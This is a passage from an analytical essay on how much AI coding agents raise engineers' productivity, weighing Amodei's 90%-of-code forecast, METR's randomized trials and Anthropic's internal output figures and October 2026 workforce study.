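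Heavy users of agents also count for more in a company-wide share of lines, because they produce more lines. Suppose a company has two teams of equal size. One merges 9,000 lines, 95% of them written by AI, and the other merges 1,000 lines, 20% of them written by AI. AI's share of the company's code is then 87.5%, though half of the engineers still write most of their own code.

### Whether the 90% forecast came true

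If Amodei meant all the code in the world, he was clearly wrong. In September 2025, when his six months were up, The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but later and better sources also put the share far below 90%. A study in *Science* that Nolan cites found in January 2026 that AI had written about 29% of the US Python functions it examined on the code-sharing site GitHub. Nineteen months after the prediction, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reported that developers surveyed by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, put the share at 47%.

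In an October 2025 interview with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, Amodei called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude was really writing 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that this was so on many teams, but "not uniformly". Journalists mostly reported the first answer.

The most careful check is *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published a little over seven months after the prediction. Its author, who had expected the prediction to fail, gave Amodei the benefit of the doubt by considering only Anthropic. The analysis covered merged code of the kind that the company's employees write or might have written. It excluded one-off scripts and code that models generate in bulk during training. It included extra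 code that staff would not have bothered to write without AI, which counted in Amodei's favour.

By that test, Redwood Research estimated that Claude's share was around 50%, with a minority of teams at about 90%. If the count included all code that was at all useful, even scripts that ran once, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. The author had no internal count and relied on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees.

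Including throwaway code in the count could plausibly support part of Amodei's claim, but supporting all of it would require a lot of throwaway code. If Claude wrote 50% of merged code and all throwaway code, Anthropic would have needed two throwaway lines for every three merged lines to bring Claude's share of the total to 70%, and four throwaway lines for every merged line to bring it to 90%.

Redwood Research expected a reasonable version of the prediction to come true in 9 to 15 months, between December 2025 and June 2026. The later figures fit this fairly well. Anthropic's spokesperson put the share at 70% to 90% in January 2026, and by the company's count of merged lines it was above 80% in May. If that count missed as much of Claude's work as Anthropic suggests, the true share may have passed 90% by early summer. The first company-wide figure above 90% that does not depend on an executive's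 estimate is for September 2026, a year after Amodei's deadline.

Amodei was therefore wrong about the date by at least several months, but right that the share at his own company would soon reach 90%. Few people would have guessed that when the share was in the low single digits. The later figures do not make his October 2025 statement accurate, and the criticism of it in Redwood Research's post still holds. The post also notes in his defense that he said only that AI *may* be writing essentially all code after twelve months, though people often quote him as having been sure of it.

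### Why a high share shows neither time saved nor jobs replaced

Early in 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei himself called AI writing 90% of lines of code "a very weak criterion". He was answering Patel, who had brought up compilers, which translate an engineer's code into instructions a processor can run. In a sense compilers have written all software for decades, but that share doesn't show how much time they save.

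With agents, too, AI's share of the code doesn't show whether engineers write less themselves. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If the engineer still writes 100 and an agent adds 900, AI's share is 90%. If the total stays at 100 and the agent writes 90, the share is also 90%, but the engineer writes a tenth as much as before.

Some of the code at Anthropic would clearly not have been written without AI. Anthropic reports that its staff use Claude for exploratory tools and for cleanup that they had put off for years. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they did not save four years of work, because nobody was going to spend that long on them. Epoch AI makes the same point about its estimates of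 how long the work in one of OpenAI's public codebases would have taken without AI. It treats them as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would build less, or build differently.

Agents can also write more lines than a job needs. According to Nolan, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has found that models overcomplicate code and leave unused pieces in it. The programmer Willison said in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* that he could now produce 10,000 lines in a day, most of which worked, and wondered whether that was a good thing.

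People disagree about how much a high share of AI-written code raises productivity. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate code of very low value. A reader replied that this was hard to believe of merged code, because engineers are responsible for the quality of what they merge, so quality would have to have fallen a long way. The reader would have been surprised if the engineers were less than four times as productive.

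The disagreement is about how much an extra line of code is worth. Suppose an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day now writes 60, and an agent adds 540. AI's share is 90%. If the agent's lines are worth as much as the engineer's, output has risen sixfold. If each is worth a tenth as much, output has risen by 14%. Review should keep out bad code, and by May 2026 many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was about as good as their own. But well-written code can still have little value if hardly anyone needed what it does. So a guess that output has less than doubled is compatible with high standards of review, though AI's share of the code can't be used to check that guess.

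The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much time engineers save, because they still have to specify and check the code. For example, suppose an engineer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code. If an agent takes over all of it and the engineer spends 10 hours writing instructions and checking the results, AI's share is 100%, but the engineer saves only 6 hours, or 15% of the week. If the instructions and checking took 18 hours, AI's share would still be 100%, but the work would take the engineer 2 hours longer than before.

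A high share says even less about jobs. In September 2025 Amodei complained that people thought his prediction had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". He told Benioff, in a passage quoted on the blog pinishv, that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs just as many engineers, and might need more. Rao said that Anthropic had in fact hired a lot more people. To Patel, Amodei described a series of stages that he thought people had been running together:

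1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes all of them.
3. AI does 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up machines, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does all the tasks that engineers do today, and engineers move on to new ones, such as managing the AI.
5. Companies want 90% fewer engineers.

Amodei expects the industry to reach the last stage, and thinks it is moving through the earlier ones very quickly. Only the last stage necessarily involves replacing staff. Anthropic had reached the first stage by September 2026, by its own count, and Cherny and roon had reached the second in their own work months earlier.

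The share of code also becomes a less useful measure as it rises. When AI's share of an engineer's code goes from 90% to 99%, the engineer writes only a tenth as much of each project by hand, but the published figure rises by just nine points. The figure can't rise past 100%, even though the last three stages are still to come at that point.

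## Time saved on a task in randomized trials

Whether AI saves an engineer time depends on how long the same work would have taken without it. Nobody can observe that directly, because an engineer who has fixed a bug with an agent's help can't then fix it for the first time alone.

Surveys rely on people's guesses about how they would have done without AI. With company records, researchers can compare people who use AI a lot with people who use it little, but the heavy users may have been faster to begin with. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) reduced this problem by comparing each of 16,223 Microsoft engineers with themselves over 43 weeks. For the same amount of coding time, engineers completed an estimated 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks when they used Copilot most than in weeks when they didn't use it. Lasting differences in skill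 can't explain that gap, but engineers may have used Copilot more in weeks when their tasks suited it. All three researchers work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

A randomized trial assigns people or tasks at random to work with or without AI. Hard tasks, bad days and enthusiastic engineers are then spread roughly evenly between the two groups, and more evenly in larger trials. If one group is faster by more than chance could plausibly explain, AI is the cause. The result is an average that covers only the people and tasks in the trial.

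### Early trials

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked 95 developers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot, which at the time suggested code as they typed, took 55.8% less time, making them more than twice as fast on this one small task. METR's researchers later objected that the task was unlike most software work and that the model's training data probably included many similar programs.

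In 2024, Google ran a trial with 96 of its engineers on a harder task in C++. *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity*, a summary of eight studies, reports a 21% improvement in speed for this trial, with a wide margin of error.

In the largest of the early trials, Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave a random selection of their developers an assistant that suggested code completions during their ordinary work. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined the results for 4,867 developers in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* and found that those who used the assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. The effect also varied between companies. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that, in related work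 by Cui and colleagues, access to Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

Even in a randomized trial, a count of pull requests can overstate how much useful work AI adds, because developers with AI may split the same change into smaller pieces. To avoid this, researchers have to define the tasks before randomly assigning access to AI.

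### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 open-source developers. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code on average. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

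Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and otherwise they couldn't use generative AI. Most recorded their screens. They submitted the finished work to the project's usual review and reported how long they had spent, including time on the reviewers' corrections.

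The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each. Most of the work took place in February and March 2025. When they used AI, they mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Because the tasks ranged from minutes to hours, METR estimated the effect of AI as a percentage, using this equation:

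log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. The variable AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it didn't, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. The percentage change in time due to AI is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 means 19% more time.

By chance, the coin flips allowed AI on slightly harder tasks, and the forecast F corrects for this. Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer in a plain comparison of averages and 19% longer after the correction. In a later update, METR (2026) gave a 95% confidence interval for the corrected estimate of 2% to 39% longer. The trial is therefore decent evidence that AI did not save these developers time, but much weaker evidence of how much it slowed them down.

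The developers had expected to save 24% of their time. After the trial, they believed they had saved 20%. METR also paid 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and their predictions were further off than the developers'.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI for a task that takes 100 without it |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
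| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 (interval: 102 to 139) |

The developers judged fairly well how long each task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. But they misjudged how AI affected those times.

The developers reported their own hours, so METR checked them against the length of the screen recordings. On tasks with both measures, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the reported hours. METR also found only three cases of cheating in 54 recordings of tasks where developers weren't allowed to use AI.

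### Why AI slowed the developers down

METR considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, though the trial was too small to confirm any of them separately.

One reason for the slowdown was the developers' overconfidence in AI. They could stop using it whenever it slowed them down, so in principle they should have lost almost no time, but they kept using it because they thought it was helping.

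They also knew their projects very well, so AI could help them less. The slowdown was larger on tasks developers had rated as familiar. Some found AI very useful on unfamiliar tasks. One developer working with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change to the code) for the first time thought AI had saved three hours.

The size of the projects was a third cause. Developers reported that the tools made stray edits in large files and broke about as much as they fixed. The tools were also unreliable in general. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted. On recorded tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

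Finally, the developers relied on unwritten knowledge that the models had no access to, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because old data depended on it.

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, so the result might also reflect a lack of practice, but AI slowed those who had used it about as much as those who hadn't. One developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to save about 25%. After METR published the paper, a second developer reported having used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial, and including that person's tasks reduces the saving to about zero.

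One participant, the only active maintainer of a project that reproduces much of a web browser, later described the experience in an essay. The developer completed 19 tasks over a month of weekends, nine of them with AI allowed. The agent didn't follow the project's style even when neighbouring folders had plenty of examples. When implementing web standards, the models used outdated versions from their training, and one kept adding a constant that the current standard doesn't have. A task that the developer had expected to take half an hour took more than four hours. That overrun alone proves little about the effect of AI, because the developer also overestimated some tasks and underestimated others when working without it.

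The same developer found repetitive work more enjoyable with the agent, because getting it to write a whole test unaided became a kind of game. That may partly explain why the work felt faster than it was. Other participants said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. Some of them may have been willing to give up a little speed for easier work.

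### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code were much more widely used. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. As before, a coin flip decided whether developers could use AI on each task, but METR now paid them $50 an hour instead of $150.

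The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). If the estimate for returning developers is right, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take them 82 minutes with it, compared with 119 minutes in the first trial. But both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable.

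The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. One developer from the first trial felt torn about taking part again, writing "I really like using AI!" Of the developers who did join, between 30% and 50% said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

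Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't help with the rest. AI then reduces the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI helps with from the trial, the trial covers seven tasks, and AI reduces their total from 14 hours to 12. The measured saving is then 14%, even though the trial randomly assigns which of those seven tasks can use AI.

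Some developers also failed to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, work without AI would look quicker than it was. Agents also made time harder to record. A developer who starts an agent and works on something else for an hour has to decide how much of that hour to count toward the first task, and counting all of it makes AI look slow.

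METR concludes that the estimates are probably too low, and that developers probably benefited more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. That seems right, since the largest known biases all lower the estimates. Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, a smaller problem that could bias the estimates in either direction. The trial overstated the benefit if they wrote worse code with AI, and understated it if they used AI to add tests and documentation that they would otherwise have skipped.

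METR has considered several new designs. It could run shorter trials at higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to take part, or give everyone the same tasks, so that nobody can withhold any. It could also have each developer use AI for all tasks or none, though even more people might decline to take part. As of late August 2026, METR's list of its research included no trial that used any of these designs.

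In the meantime, METR has tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. For one of them, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. Depending on the person, the estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff had spent. The person at the top of the range ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on productivity gains, partly because the staff would never have done some of the work without AI.

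In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the first trial and may have corrected their guesses for it, or overcorrected. As far as METR knows, that trial is still the only field study to collect developers' estimates of how AI affects their speed and also measure the effect. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the two is a good reason to distrust people's estimates, but one study doesn't justify subtracting 40 points from every survey result.

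### Trials of 2026 agents

*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) describes a much larger trial, which Stanford researchers ran on one day in August 2026 at a large IT services company in India. The trial had no published results when it was registered. The researchers randomized 6,806 employees and expected about 5,000 to attend. One group had no AI, a second had Copilot with Claude Haiku, a small and cheap model, and a third could also use the stronger Sonnet and Opus models. Each participant had seven hours for 14 programming tasks in an application whose code had never been online.

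The design avoids many of the problems in METR's follow-up. Everyone gets the same tasks, so nobody can hold any back. The company withdrew its employees' usual AI tools without warning, and employees learned which group they were in only when they logged in. The outcome is a score from hidden tests, so nobody has to report their own time. But to leave something for people to contribute, the researchers removed every task that the strongest model, given a formal description, had solved on its first attempt. This also removed the work on which agents save the most time, so the results may understate what agents do for a company that can hand such tasks over to them.

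One randomized trial of a 2026 agent has produced results, but its participants were social scientists. According to *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic recruited 1,208 researchers who work with quantitative data, 248 of whom already used coding agents, and gave a random group access to Claude Code. After six months, those with access had started 14% more projects than the control group, but they hadn't submitted or posted significantly more papers, and their work scored no better on quality.

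Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had no obvious reason to want that result. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, and more of the extra projects may turn into papers later. Still, of all the trials, this one comes closest to the situation of a lab researcher, who also codes to answer a question and then has to interpret the answer.

Studies without randomization show a similar pattern in software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched users of AI tools with similar developers, using data on more than 100,000 people. Commits (saved changes to code) rose by 40% with code completion, and by 180% once developers had progressed to autonomous agents. The effect on finished releases was much smaller. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage didn't rise.

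Microsoft engineers merged about 24% more pull requests after adopting Claude Code or Copilot's command-line agent in early 2026, according to AlgeriaTech. The underlying study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), compares adopters with non-adopters. The gain was more than 50% for those who used the agents five days a week, but it would take a randomized trial to tell whether frequent use made those engineers more productive or engineers with a lot of suitable work used the agents more often.

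### Who saves the most time

In the early trials, less experienced developers mostly benefited more. Cui and colleagues found that these developers were more likely to use the assistant and gained more from it. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its summary, that senior developers who knew their codebase showed little or no measurable gain. METR's first trial fits this, since its developers were experts on their own projects and lost the most time on the tasks they knew best.

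In Google's trial, by contrast, engineers who spent more hours a day on code-related work saved more time with AI. This may be because they were better at judging what to ask for and what to accept, but with only 96 participants, it may also be due to chance.

Agents could change who benefits. A completion tool mainly supplies knowledge that a senior engineer already has, such as the name of a function. An agent does the whole task, so the person has to specify it well and notice when the result is wrong. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people who knew more about their subject succeeded more often and got more work out of Claude per instruction. But on coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. Knowing what the program is for seems to matter more than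 being a professional programmer. The study was not randomized, however, and experts may simply have brought tasks they knew would work.

The Stanford trial should give a better answer because it measured six components of expertise beforehand, including coding knowledge, years of experience and working memory. Its researchers predicted that AI would help people more the higher they scored on each component. If they are right, the result will be the opposite of the pattern in the completion trials.

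### How far the trials apply to lab staff

None of these trials was designed to study the people who build frontier models. METR's first trial is the most careful, but the developers in it differ from lab staff in several ways that affect how much time AI saves.

The largest difference is in the tools, and it strongly suggests a larger time saving. The tasks in the trial averaged two hours. By METR's measure, the best Claude model then available failed at more than half of software tasks that long. A year later, the best Claude model succeeded half the time on tasks several times as long. Staff have far less to clean up when a model reliably finishes two-hour tasks. Lab staff can also run several agents at once, while METR's trials measured one task at a time.

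The effect of incentives is less clear. METR paid its developers by the hour, so working slowly didn't reduce their pay. Lab employees have deadlines and a reason to stop using a tool that slows them down. But they have to notice the slowdown first, and METR's developers didn't. Some technology companies also push their staff to use AI, as Meta did with its targets for AI-assisted code, and people under such pressure may use it where it doesn't help.

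Differences between codebases could make the time saved at a lab either smaller or larger than in METR's trial. Models were probably trained on many open-source projects, but a lab's code is private, so agents start with less information about it and save less time. But few lab engineers know their code as well as METR's developers knew theirs, because labs have hired quickly and Claude wrote most of the code that Anthropic merged in 2026. An agent saves more time for someone who would otherwise have to work out what unfamiliar code does.

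An engineer who has stopped writing code by hand will be slower without AI than before, and a trial would count that slowdown as part of the time AI saves. Becker and colleagues raise this possibility for developers whose skills decline after long use of AI. A lab could then measure a large benefit from AI even if its engineers were no faster with it than they were before they adopted it.

The developers in METR's trial also had to satisfy strict reviewers, who expected documentation, tests and a consistent style. A researcher who writes a script for one experiment can ignore most of that, so AI should save more time. It should save less on code for training runs, where a subtle mistake can produce wrong numbers without any error message and someone has to check the result carefully. If a test run takes a day and a half on the cluster, writing the code in one hour instead of four hardly changes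 when the researcher gets the result.

METR's trials also left out meetings, code review and decisions about what to build. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with an agent, at four times the usual speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, that day's output would have taken 16 hours of coding and four of meetings, or 20 hours instead of eight, which suggests an uplift of 2.5. But if the researcher also split the day evenly before AI, that earlier day's work would now take one hour of coding and four of meetings, or five hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.6.

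*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) analyzes this difference with a simple economic model. The value of the researcher's work rises by a factor of at least 1.6, because the researcher could do the old day's work and still have three hours left, and at most 2.5, because nobody would have chosen to do all that coding at the old speed. METR thinks the tasks in its trials fell between the work people chose before AI and the work they choose with it. Surveys of lab staff tend to produce the higher figure if people estimate how long everything they did this week would have taken without AI.

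## Output per employee inside the labs

A frontier lab's own records cover employees using the newest agents on their ordinary work for months at a time, which the trials did not. Companies usually summarize such records as output per employee, the amount a company or team produces in a period divided by its number of employees.

Output per employee is easy to confuse with uplift, which compares what people produce with AI to what the same people would produce without it. Output per employee compares one year with another, or one company with another, so it also reflects everything else that differs between them. Suppose 10 engineers merged 100 changes a month in 2024, and a team of 20 merged 600 a month in 2026. Output per employee has tripled, from 10 changes a month to 30. If the 20 engineers would have merged 200 changes without AI, their uplift is also 3. But if they have moved from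 maintaining an old product to writing a new one, they might have merged 400 without AI, and their uplift is only 1.5. The company's records show how many changes the team merged, but not how many it would have merged without AI.

Anthropic has published several figures of both kinds, with different baselines:

| Period | Measure | Multiple | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Staff's own estimate of their productivity | 1.5 | Working without Claude |
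| 2025 | Merged pull requests per engineer per day | 1.67 | Before engineering adopted Claude Code |
| March 2026 | Research staff's own estimate of their output | 4 | Working without any AI |
| April to June 2026 | Merged lines per engineer per day | 8 | 2024 |
| Mid-2026 | Commits per engineer | 5.1 | December 2025 |

### The August 2025 study

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive because of it. They estimated that a year earlier they had used it in 28% of their work and gained 20% in productivity. One in seven said that Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

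Most of the reported gain was in volume. For almost every kind of task, staff said they spent slightly less time and produced much more. Some people spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or because they kept working on problems they would once have abandoned. Anthropic could not tell how people used the time they saved.

The sample probably leaned toward people with strong opinions about Claude. Just over half of the respondents answered a general post in the company's Slack channels. The rest were the 31% who replied when Anthropic messaged 207 people directly. The first item on Anthropic's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, is the respondent's name, so employees knew their employer could see what they thought of its main product. The apparent doubling of AI use within a year is also rough, because employees had to remember how much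 they had used AI 12 months before and chose from bands 20 percentage points wide.

Merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when Anthropic's engineering organization adopted Claude Code. Anthropic treats this as rough confirmation of the 50% gain reported in the survey, but that gain is relative to working without Claude. Staff said Claude was already adding 20% a year earlier, so the survey implies growth of only 25% over the year (1.5 divided by 1.2). Staff may have underestimated how much Claude helped, or the average pull request may have become smaller or less useful. The survey also included researchers, while the pull request count covered engineers.

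Respondents estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. That work included interactive dashboards, documentation, tests and small tools. The team that trains the base models used Claude Code largely to build new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments.

The 50% gain is harder to interpret because about 16% of everything the staff did (27% of 59%) was work that nobody would otherwise have done. If that share applies to output, a person who went from 100 units to 150 was producing about 126 units of the old kind of work and 24 units of new work. The real gain is then close to 50% if the extra experiments and dashboards were worth as much as the rest, and close to 26% if they were worth very little.

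### Four times the output and eight times the code

By March 2026, Anthropic's staff could use a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. That month, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with it as without any AI. The estimate covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless, so it should exclude most of the extra work they did only because they had AI. This makes the poll a direct attempt to measure uplift, and better defined than the August survey.

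The March uplift estimate of 4 relies on respondents' guesses. In a footnote to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the question's exact definition, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. One likely mistake is to answer for coding alone and forget about meetings and other work. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was "somewhat lower" than 4, but finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

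Relying on memory is another problem when employees estimate how much AI has changed their output. By May 2026, one Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. People in that position have to compare their current work with what they remember of a way of working they have largely given up, including how well they did it.

The essay's best-known figure, drawn from code records, is that the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day from April to June 2026 as in 2024. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as agents began to work alone for longer. The essay's opening instead gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which would make the multiple somewhat smaller because output was already rising in 2025.

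Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. The company also says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines of code, which removes one motive for padding.

Code has become easy to produce everywhere. Developers made about one billion commits on GitHub in all of 2025. By mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, or roughly 14 billion a year. Anthropic mentions this because it strains GitHub's capacity, but it is also a good reason not to equate code with value, since the world's software did not become 14 times as useful in a year.

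The poll and the code records can both be roughly right. If the fourfold estimate also applied to engineers, they would have done about four times as much useful work with eight times as many lines of code, so the average line would contribute about half as much as before.

### The October 2026 report

On October 16, 2026, Anthropic published its most thorough study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The study found that the company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박정환, 2026), lists the study's sources: employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output for each job, staff surveys, Slack activity, calendars, interviewers' scorecards and interviews with 17 employees. Anthropic published charts and totals without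 the underlying data, so outsiders can't reproduce the results.

The researchers measured output in commits for engineers, database queries for data scientists, and contracts for lawyers, setting each measure to 100 in December 2025. Engineers reached 5.1 times the December level about six months later. The report's widely quoted ratio of six agent hours to every employee hour is a measure of input, so it does not belong with these figures.

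If commits and lines of code grew at about the same rate, the eightfold and fivefold figures together imply that an engineer at the end of 2025 was producing about 1.6 times as much code as in 2024, which is close to the 67% rise in pull requests. Most of the growth would then have taken place between December 2025 and mid-2026. Engineers don't become five times as skilled in half a year, so better agents are the obvious explanation for most of the extra code. They are a less certain explanation for the extra commits, because an agent may commit more often than a person would, which raises the count without adding code.

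In sales, growing demand can look like growing productivity. A salesperson can close more deals because Claude drafts the emails, or because more companies want to buy Claude. One account manager estimated that Claude had automated about 20% of routine work, which is too little to explain a large rise in deals. Anthropic also tripled in size within a year, and such growth changes what many employees do.

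According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, Anthropic's inflation-adjusted revenue per employee in its fifth year was two to four times that of Google in 2003 and Meta in 2009, when those companies were about as old. But revenue per employee depends heavily on how many people want the product and what they will pay for it. Some of that revenue also has to be spent on computing power, and serving a large language model takes far more computing than answering a search query did in 2003. The comparison is decent evidence that a company can now grow large with few staff, but we can't infer much from it about how much AI helps each of them.

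### Engineers who adopted agents and engineers who did not

To separate the effect of agents from everything else that was changing, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who had not. They counted someone as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. Their method, a regression with person and month fixed effects, has this general form:

output = a + m + β·D + ε

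Output is what one engineer contributes in one month. The term a is that engineer's usual level, and m is whatever affected all engineers that month. D is 0 before the engineer adopts agents and 1 afterwards, so β is the estimated effect of adoption. The last term, ε, is the variation the equation leaves unexplained.

For example, suppose one engineer makes 20 commits a month, adopts agents, and then makes 50. Over the same months, a colleague who hasn't adopted them goes from 10 to 15. The method compares each person with their own past, so it doesn't matter that the first engineer was always more prolific. The colleague's 5 extra commits suggest that something other than agents raised everyone's output by about 5. The method subtracts this from the adopter's 30 extra commits and attributes the remaining 25 to agents.

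Output rose quickly and by a statistically significant amount among the employees who adopted AI, according to a Chinese news account, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. This is better evidence than the company-wide rise in commits because it follows the same people over time, which removes the effect of changes in staff. For instance, Anthropic had begun hiring a smaller share of juniors, which could raise average output even if nobody used AI.

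The month term also matters. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents arrived. Their coding effort stayed about the same, but their reviews of one another's code became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews changed in much the same way among 228 developers whose repositories had no agent activity, so the cause was probably something wider than the agents.

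Even with a comparison group, the estimate can be biased because engineers chose when to adopt agents, a limit Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge. If the engineer in the example started using agents because they moved to a project that needed a lot of new code, their output might have risen from 20 to 40 commits anyway. Agents would then have added 10 commits, but the estimate would still be 25. The person term removes lasting differences between people, but not the effect of a change that coincides with adoption.

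New employees could cause the same error. In a company that has tripled within a year, about two thirds of the staff are new. Someone who joins in January, takes up agents in February and knows the codebase by April would have contributed more in April than in February even without agents. If the engineers who had not adopted agents mostly knew the code already, their output wouldn't show this improvement, and the method would attribute the newcomer's gain from learning the codebase to the agent.

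The 74 engineers who rarely used agents may also have been unusual, because anyone at Anthropic who still rarely used them by 2026 probably had a reason, such as work that agents did badly. The comparison therefore can't show what would happen if those engineers adopted agents too.

Comparing people who chose to use AI with people who didn't can be misleading. In Anthropic's trial with social scientists, giving randomly chosen participants free access to Claude Code did not lead to more papers. Yet according to Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), social scientists who had taken up coding agents on their own produced more research than those who hadn't, and an automated grader scored their work higher. The trial was a fairly weak test, since free access lasted only two months and 42% of those who received it used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the control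 group. Still, a likely reason for the contrast is that productive researchers adopt new tools sooner. The comparison of Anthropic's engineers is less prone to this bias because it follows each person over time, but it didn't assign agents at random either.

Other flaws would make the estimated effect too small. Someone with four agent sessions a month counted as a non-adopter, even if they used a chatbot all day. The comparison therefore measures what regular use of agents adds to other uses of AI, which is less than the full uplift from AI. Non-adopters could also benefit from tools their colleagues had built with agents. But they may have spent more time reviewing adopters' code, which would lower their own output and raise the estimate.

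### Whether the extra code was worse

More code might mean more bad code, so Wilmers and colleagues compared code that agents wrote with code that people wrote by hand. They matched the two by person, month and folder so that differences in how careful engineers were, or in how difficult parts of the codebase were, wouldn't skew the comparison.

They then looked for signs of trouble, such as code deleted within 90 days, deletions that were part of a bug fix, and changes that were explicitly reversed. They also counted comments that switch off automatic warnings, notes marking unfinished work, and tests that engineers had labelled unreliable. They found no statistically significant evidence that agents' code was more likely than people's to be deleted or reversed.

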